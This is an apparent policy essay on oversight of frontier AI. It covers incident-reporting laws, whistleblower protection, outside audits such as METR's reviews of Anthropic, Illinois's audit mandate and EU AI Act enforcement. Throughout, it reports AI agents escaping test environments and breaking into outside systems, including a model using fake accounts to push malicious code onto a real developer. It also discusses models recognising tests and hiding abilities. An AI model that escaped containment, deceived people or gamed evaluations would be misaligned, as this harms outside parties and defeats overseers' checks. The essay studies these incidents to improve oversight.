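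The Hugging Face case went much as those critics predicted. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the attack became public, then subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about the security of its models, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (2026). So the state had to use its general investigative powers to get the sort of information that people expect a reporting law to supply. When Bonta sued in November, he also said OpenAI had failed to give detailed information about dozens of other incidents, according to Lecher's *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026).

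The title page of the California Department of Justice's complaint in that suit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, and does not mention SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were already getting out. No court has ruled on this yet. If the allegation is true, it shows that a published assurance is worth little when nobody can check it.

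Both California and OpenAI now want a broader law. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI, which lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked the state in August 2026 to require monitoring of models still in development. The cost of that monitoring might also hold back smaller rivals. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) includes wider incident reporting among its recommendations. The legislature has not acted on them.

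### The comparison with aviation

People who favour incident reporting often point to aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood their clearance to land. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

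The United States then set up a national system for reporting near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran it at first, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over. Pilots and controllers report their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names, looks for patterns and sends out warnings. In return, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days and it involved no crime or accident.

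Near misses in aviation are more common than disasters and often have the same causes, so a regulator that hears about them can act before anyone dies. The same is true of AI, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act lack most of what makes aviation's incident reporting system work.

SB 53's incident reporting rules cover few near misses, because three of the four categories require that harm has already happened. Under a similar rule, the United crew would not have had to report its near miss in 1974.

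They also offer little reason to be candid. Both states keep reports from the public, but a company worried about a lawsuit cares more about what the government will do. New York's text tells the office that receives a report to consider passing it to the attorney general, who can sue the company that sent it. Suppose a company sees a one in ten chance that anyone will find out about an incident it ought to report. A first offence then carries an expected fine of $100,000 for keeping quiet, while reporting might start an investigation that costs far more. (Getting caught would also damage the company's reputation, so the real choice is less lopsided than this.)

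A common objection to the comparison with aviation is that aviation has far more to learn from. American controllers handle tens of thousands of flights a day, and aircraft designs stay in service for decades. Frontier AI has a handful of developers who replace their models within months, so a lesson about one model may be out of date by the time a regulator has written it up.

Incident reports can help prevent later failures, even though some will become less relevant as models change. Companies run many identical copies of each model, so a flaw in one copy is present in all of them. Different models also fail in similar ways. Newsom's office refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. A warning about how agents escape a certain kind of test environment would probably be useful to every developer that uses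 that kind, even after the models change.

Penalty-free reporting is much harder to defend for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that let its agents attack someone else than for a pilot who honestly reports a mistake. A blanket waiver would let the company avoid penalties just by filing a form. A sensible compromise, which neither state has tried, would be to forgive near misses that a company reports promptly and keep the penalties for real harm and for concealment.

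### When employees speak up

If the state can't inspect companies and the companies have reasons to keep quiet, much depends on whether their employees speak up. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for disclosing a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. It also bans contracts that prevent such disclosures. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel for those employees to raise concerns.

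SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing the group and weakening the safeguards. An engineer in another department who finds something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. That law is a poor fit for AI because much of what might worry an engineer is legal.

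The law protects an employee's disclosure only if it is made to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem. Disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators are not protected.

A dispute at OpenAI shows why that matters. In October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with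 METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders would struggle to tell which account was right, and the dismissal could do damage either way. Even if a company sincerely believes it is enforcing a legitimate confidentiality rule, colleagues who see a safety researcher lose a job may decide to keep their own worries to themselves.

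SB 53 might not protect the researcher even if the motive was retaliation. The researcher's work qualifies for protection, but the law does not cover disclosures to a private organisation such as the evaluator. The legislature could fix this by adding accredited evaluators to the list of protected recipients. Companies would reasonably want limits on what staff may share, since details of a model's weaknesses can help people misuse it, but the law could hold the evaluator to the same secrecy. New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

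### Does disclosure change anything?

Many people who want stronger rules regard these requirements as paperwork. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that nothing in California sets a standard models must meet before release, and that companies write most of the disclosures themselves. Newsom has said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", and Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes this remark to criticize the law.

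SB 53 may also lead companies to publish weaker commitments. Before 2026, a company could put an ambitious commitment in its framework and quietly miss it. Now the attorney general can fine it for doing so, and the easiest way to avoid a fine is to promise less. New York's law lets a developer rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes any material change with a justification within 30days, which makes a weakened commitment visible but doesn't prevent it.

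The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The better argument is that other safeguards need the information. Outside auditors need a written framework to audit against. A regulator with the power to stop a model must first know that something is wrong, and a court deciding whether a company was careless will want to know what the company knew and when. Disclosure laws are therefore worth having but not enough on their own, because the information is useful only if somebody can act on it.

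California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents were escaping in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Which of the two happened matters for the design of a reporting law. If OpenAI saw the signs and ignored them, a duty to report near misses could have alerted the state, and perhaps Hugging Face, before the attack. If OpenAI missed them, no reporting deadline would have helped, and the useful rule would have been one requiring it to watch its models more closely.

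## Outside audits of frontier developers

Under SB 53, California still relies mostly on what developers say about themselves. In an outside audit, someone else does the checking, and experts placed outside checking at or near the top in all three surveys described earlier. But the word "audit" is used for at least three different kinds of checks, and a developer can pass one and fail another.

Some auditors test a model by giving it tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network, and recording what it does. Others look for gaps in a company's written argument that its models are safe enough. Compliance auditors check whether the company follows its own rules. Suppose a safety framework requires a test for bioweapons knowledge before every release, and the company always runs it, but the test is so poor that a dangerous model would pass. A compliance auditor would find nothing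 wrong. An auditor reviewing the company's argument ought to object to the test, and one running a better test might find the danger.

### METR's review of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a long report on the dangers its models might pose. Part of it concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR whether that part of the argument holds up, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and call their review "relatively lightweight".

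Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide from testers, that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It adds that Anthropic's monitoring and security would probably stop much of any remaining harm. The evidence includes experience with earlier models, a study of how Anthropic trained the current ones, and tests of their behaviour.

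METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had claimed. But METR thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. Limited capability provides less protection as models improve, whereas good monitoring might still work on a more capable successor.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one, and a reassuring result is little evidence of safety if a dangerous model would have produced it too. Anthropic concedes some of this, acknowledging that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, that their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they grow, and that they may recognise tests more often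 than it thinks.

The material that Anthropic withheld from the public made METR more worried, because it included examples that led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public version therefore got too favourable a picture and had no way to find this out. This is probably the best argument for outside review in the episode.

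Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR says the company's feedback led only to minor changes and altered no conclusion. The published verdict is blunt, which suggests that the veto did not lead the reviewers to soften their judgment. Still, when a company holds a veto, the public sees only the reviews that the company allows.

### What closer access adds

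Anthropic has since loosened these terms. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, adds that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

Three weeks later, METR published a better-informed assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time about AI that automates research, including research on AI. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

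Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered to those conclusions. Anthropic's reason is fair, since a description of how a company speeds up its research could help rivals do the same. But redacting this evidence means the public has to take more on trust when the auditor knows more. The lightweight October review was published in full, while the much better informed November review lost most of its best evidence.

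Outside reviewers also find more mundane problems. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, from February, it noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also found the survey too small and too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, and said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

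Preparing for an audit can itself uncover incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that company staff gathering transcripts for METR in August found a fourth incident in a set the search had missed. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

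### Levels of access and assurance

The word "audit" may describe either a week of testing through a chat window or a year of work with access to the developer's offices, though the first supports much weaker conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence a result deserves. Several of the paper's many contributors work for groups that carry out such assessments, including METR, so they have some interest in seeing the field grow.

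The levels differ partly in what the auditor may see. With black-box access, the auditor sends a model inputs and reads its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations. Gray-box access is somewhere in between. The auditor also needs information about the company, including its records of who approved a release, its past incidents and what its computers are doing.

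| Level | Time and access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information about one system | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; gray-box access, internal records, interviews with staff | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
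| 3, high | Several years; white-box access and the right to examine anything | Elaborate deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At levels 1 and 2, an auditor looks for mistakes and sloppiness and assumes the company is not lying. A level 4 auditor does not assume this, because Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, they thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

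They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits at level 1. The October 2026 review probably falls short of even that level, since its reviewers relied on a single document. This limits what anyone should conclude from METR's agreement that the risk was low.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine whole companies, because a true finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A company may control its chatbot well while its staff use an internal model with far broader permissions. Or it may guard its public service carefully but leave the model's parameters easy to steal, so that a thief could run the model without the service's safeguards. METR tried something closer to this in the pilot assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI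 took part in the pilot, which assessed the danger from AI agents working inside their own companies.

### The duty to be audited in Illinois

All of these arrangements are voluntary, so a developer with something to hide can decline. Illinois is the first American state to make outside audits mandatory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act resembles the California and New York laws but also requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

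Illinois's audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the results, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Like SB 53, it requires these developers to publish, follow and annually update a safety framework.

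Lawmakers changed the bill after objections from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, reports that the amendments clarified who may act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect trade secrets, and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that if the federal government adopts audit rules that are at least as strict, Illinois can accept compliance with those instead.

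The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the act as a shift from requiring companies to document their precautions to requiring them to show that the precautions work as intended. This is an advance on SB 53, but companies still largely decide what their precautions are intended to do. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing laws set few substantive standards for auditors to apply. A developer with a modest framework could therefore get excellent audit results every year.

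The cost is small for the companies involved. At the rates above, a level 2 audit would cost about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that only just qualifies. A bigger worry is that the developer picks the auditor.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on that worry comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The formal rules looked strict: audit team members needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose certification for filing false reports.

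Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
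- They paid auditors from a central fund at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The old audit system had largely failed. Plants and auditors told the researchers that an audit report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors presumably never took them. In 29% of audits, a reading was wrongly reported as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. For particulates (soot and dust), 59% of plants broke the law, but standard audits cited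 only 7%, according to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013).

The new arrangements cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors. The plants' pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

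Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the effect of random assignment alone is unknown. They suspect the changes depend on each other. A plant can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecks the readings, and rechecking does less good if auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking for these audits, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the research.

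Illinois will let developers hire their own auditors, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Rules about auditors' qualifications will not remove the temptation to hire a lenient one, because Gujarat had such rules too. A better design would have the state assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from a common fund. Illinois already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act, and it could fund audits the same way. Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, who want accurate risk estimates because they lose money when the estimates are wrong. Brundage and colleagues also recommend more research before anyone settles on a payment model.

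Spreading an auditor's income over many clients would be harder. Rules in other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor whose clients all paid the same fees would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There are barely that many frontier developers, so an auditor would need a good deal of other business.

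Even an evaluator that takes no payment needs the company to give it access, and it may lose access to the next model if its report is harsh. The company's staff may also be wary of talking to it after the dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. Random assignment would help with access only if the law required companies to admit whichever auditor the state sent.

### Where the parallel with pollution ends

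In Gujarat, a second team could visit the same chimney and repeat the reading. Nobody can yet do this for a model's hidden dispositions, meaning what it would do in untested situations. When METR judged that the risk from misalignment was low, there was no true figure to compare its answer with, so nobody could have paid it a bonus for accuracy. A regulator could reward auditors for agreeing with one another, but that would mostly encourage them to repeat the conventional view.

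A second auditor can recheck much else about a developer, though. They can rerun a test, check whether managers signed a release checklist before or after the launch, confirm that the company is selling the model it tested, or recount a survey. The Gujarat results therefore apply fairly well to compliance audits of the kind Illinois requires, but much less well to opinions about whether a model is misaligned.

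Gujarat also had a regulator that acted on high pollution readings, sometimes by having a plant's electricity cut off. The plants would have had little reason to clean up if the regulator had ignored accurate reports. In AI, METR can publish a damning review of a company's evidence, but the company doesn't have to act on it.

### Immature tests and models that recognise them

Even when a model behaves naturally during testing, a small number of runs can miss harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left its internet connection on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer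 to accept malicious code. If each run had a nine in 43 chance of going beyond the exercise, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Rarer behaviour is much harder to catch. A tester who sees no bad behaviour in 300 runs can be about 95% sure that it occurs in fewer than 1% of them, but customers may run the model millions of times, so even a much lower rate can produce many incidents. Anthropic's original search found three break-ins among about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. A test of 300 runs would have less than a 1% chance of catching behaviour that rare. To find it, auditors need the company's logs, which black-box access does not include.

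Audit results are even harder to interpret when a model recognises that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the AISI scenario, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have realised they were being tested. If the developer and a government institute can't settle this for a case they have both studied closely, an ordinary auditor will struggle to interpret a clean result.

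Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, and keep the test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. Auditors can also study how a model behaves in real work, where there is no test to recognise. These measures are sensible but only reduce the problem, because even real events can be ambiguous. In the four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, the company's evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

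Those incidents show a risk of auditing that its supporters seldom mention. Testers usually switch off a model's cyber safeguards to see the worst it can do, so a tester's mistake can let the behaviour they are looking for happen outside the test. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests. A law that increases the number of audits should probably also set safety rules for the auditors.

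### Too few auditors, and too much trust in them

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI. By their count, METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, has 15 to 20. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Many other qualified people hold shares in the companies that need auditing. If every developer had to undergo a demanding audit tomorrow, some audits would be rushed and done by people who did not know what to look for.

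Shortages of this kind tend to ease once demand is steady, and Illinois's delay until 2028 gives firms time to hire. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills, and letting a lead auditor bring in specialists on subjects such as biosecurity. They believe the existing supply of auditors could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels. A shortage would hurt random assignment most. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms to choose from in its first year, but a choice among three or four AI evaluators, each with its own speciality, would not be very random.

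Critics also fear that a weak audit is worse than none, because people relax once they hear that somebody has checked. They can point to Enron and Wirecard, which both had financial auditors and still collapsed in accounting scandals. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what the auditor has agreed to look for.

AI audits also go out of date much faster than financial audits. METR published its November judgement sixteen weeks after the date of the models it covered, and an annual audit could leave a far longer gap. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state each audit's assurance level and the conditions its findings depend on, and want the audit to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Regulators and insurers would probably read such statements carefully, but most customers would not.

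Anthropic could easily misuse the October review by truthfully advertising that METR agreed its risk was low, without mentioning that the reviewers credited this mainly to the models' limits and thought the evidence inadequate. A law that requires companies to publish audit results should therefore also require them to publish the auditor's reasons.

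## Regulators with power to stop a model

Unlike an outside auditor, a regulator can force a company to act if the law allows it. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, fine their developers, and restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. The US federal government runs only a voluntary testing scheme, although senators have been drafting a bill that would let the government block a model's release.

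### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets basic rules for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most capable. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document how it built the model, give other firms the information they need to build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

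The stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". These are models about as capable as the most advanced ones, whose reach or failures could seriously affect health, safety or society across the EU. *Article 55* requires their developers to test them, partly by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce the risks, including those that arise during development. Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the basic duties unless their model carries systemic risk.

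The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this, but a Code of Practice does. Following the Code is one way to show compliance, and a company that prefers its own methods must persuade the Commission that they are adequate. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, quotes what may be the Code's most demanding commitment, which is to "only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if its systemic risks are acceptable. The company judges this first, but the Commission can dispute its answer. This partly addresses a concern raised in a survey by Schuett and colleagues, in which experts strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone.

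### The compute threshold

The European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model isn't among the most capable despite passing the threshold, but the stricter duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

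A common rule of thumb estimates the total:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process works out how to correct it. Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

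**6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

That is nearly four times the European threshold but well below the 10²⁶ at which California's and New York's laws begin to apply. The model would have crossed the European threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training.

Such a threshold is appealing because a company can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, whereas tests of dangerous abilities have to wait for a model to test. But a fixed threshold becomes less reliable over time, because better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If efficiency doubled every year, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ three years later, far below the threshold. As hardware gets cheaper, more ordinary models also exceed it. The threshold can therefore miss dangerous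 models while catching unremarkable ones. It also ignores the extra compute that a model may use while answering.

The Act requires the European Commission to update the threshold when necessary. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its test results, its user numbers or the tools it can operate. These are sensible fixes, but they require officials to judge how capable a model is, and the threshold was supposed to spare them much of that work.

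Retraining is harder to regulate. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations for the model above. Removing the refusals from an open-weight model takes a tiny fraction of that. So the Act's main protection is the original developer's duty to assess this risk before release.

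### What the Commission can do

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, normally starts by asking for documents. If those are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office suspects a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), these evaluators may get the model's parameters, its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, so the company can't use the logs to learn the test questions and train on those questions. METR got nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but only because Anthropic agreed.

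The Commission's independence rules are stricter than those in Illinois, which lets developers hire their own auditors. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with any developer in the previous 12 months. Only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside assessment, and this requirement could shrink the pool further.

If an evaluation finds a serious problem, the European Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act also lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €600 million. California can seek at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

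Fines take time because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act. In that case, it can order the company to keep a model off the market even before it opens any proceedings.

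This is the closest thing in the Act to the off switch that most American voters said they wanted, but it requires an apparent breach, so it would be hard to use against a dangerous model from a company that had followed every rule. The regulation also mentions only the market, so it is unclear whether an emergency order could stop a company from training a model or using it on its own computers in California. No order can recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it.

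### The first enforcement case

The Commission faced its first serious challenge before its powers took effect, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that their agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. By 1 August the Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

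Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, cited in Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the Office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

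On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings, let alone imposed a fine or restriction. That pace is not unusual for such a case, but it is slow for regulating companies that replace their models within months.

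It is also uncertain whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is put on the market or into service, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore think the Commission has no authority over these incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could nonetheless show a failure to assess risk during internal research.

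Each side can point to the text. The duty to reduce systemic risk expressly covers risks from development, and the Code of Practice applies it throughout a model's life, including before release. But a developer owes these duties only for models that the Act covers, and it might argue that an experimental model was never covered. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". An agent that reached live websites was arguably in such conditions, though the legislators presumably had planned trials in mind, not escapes.

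Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, wrote about a closely related problem before these incidents. Companies often use a model internally long before releasing it; OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Pistillo suggests that the Act does not cover testing before internal use but does cover the internal use itself, unless the company built and uses the system solely for scientific research. Pistillo presents this as one plausible reading of an open question. It may not apply to engineers using a system in San Francisco, because the Act refers to a company putting a system into service for its own use "in the Union".

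As Pistillo reads it, the Act probably would not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came from experimental models in a test environment. This is a serious gap, because a badly contained test can hurt outsiders just as a released product can. The EU could close most of it by ending the exemption whenever a test affects computers outside the company. This change would barely affect ordinary research. SB 53 at least mentions internal use explicitly, but it did not cover the attack either.

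### What Washington has and what it is considering

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, sets up a classified test of how good AI models are at cyberattacks. If a participating developer's model passes a secret threshold, the government can examine it for up to 30 days before the developer first releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials can use that time to warn those partners or prepare defences. But taking part is voluntary, and the test covers only cyber abilities, so it could miss a model whose main danger was biological.

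The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also objects that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It recommends publishing such criteria and having federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable because they could help attackers, but the case for keeping the partner criteria secret is much weaker.

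Congress has considered going further. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A company that broke the rules for 100 days could owe $100 million.

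A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), followed on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as drawn from the larger draft. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. The sponsors' description, as reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), mentions no power to block a model.

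A draft Senate bill would let the government stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. A company could challenge the government's decision in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had published no text and had yet to settle how much power the government should have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

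| | What brings a model or developer under it | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute, or designation by the Commission | Yes, including urgent orders |
| Executive Order 14409 | A classified test of cyber abilities | No |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The developer's spending on AI research | None in the sponsors' description |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | The most advanced capabilities | Yes, with a challenge in court |

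### Whether federal law should override the states

For three years, the June draft would also have overridden state laws on developing AI models, but not state laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and still let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards. The Senate draft would also override state laws.

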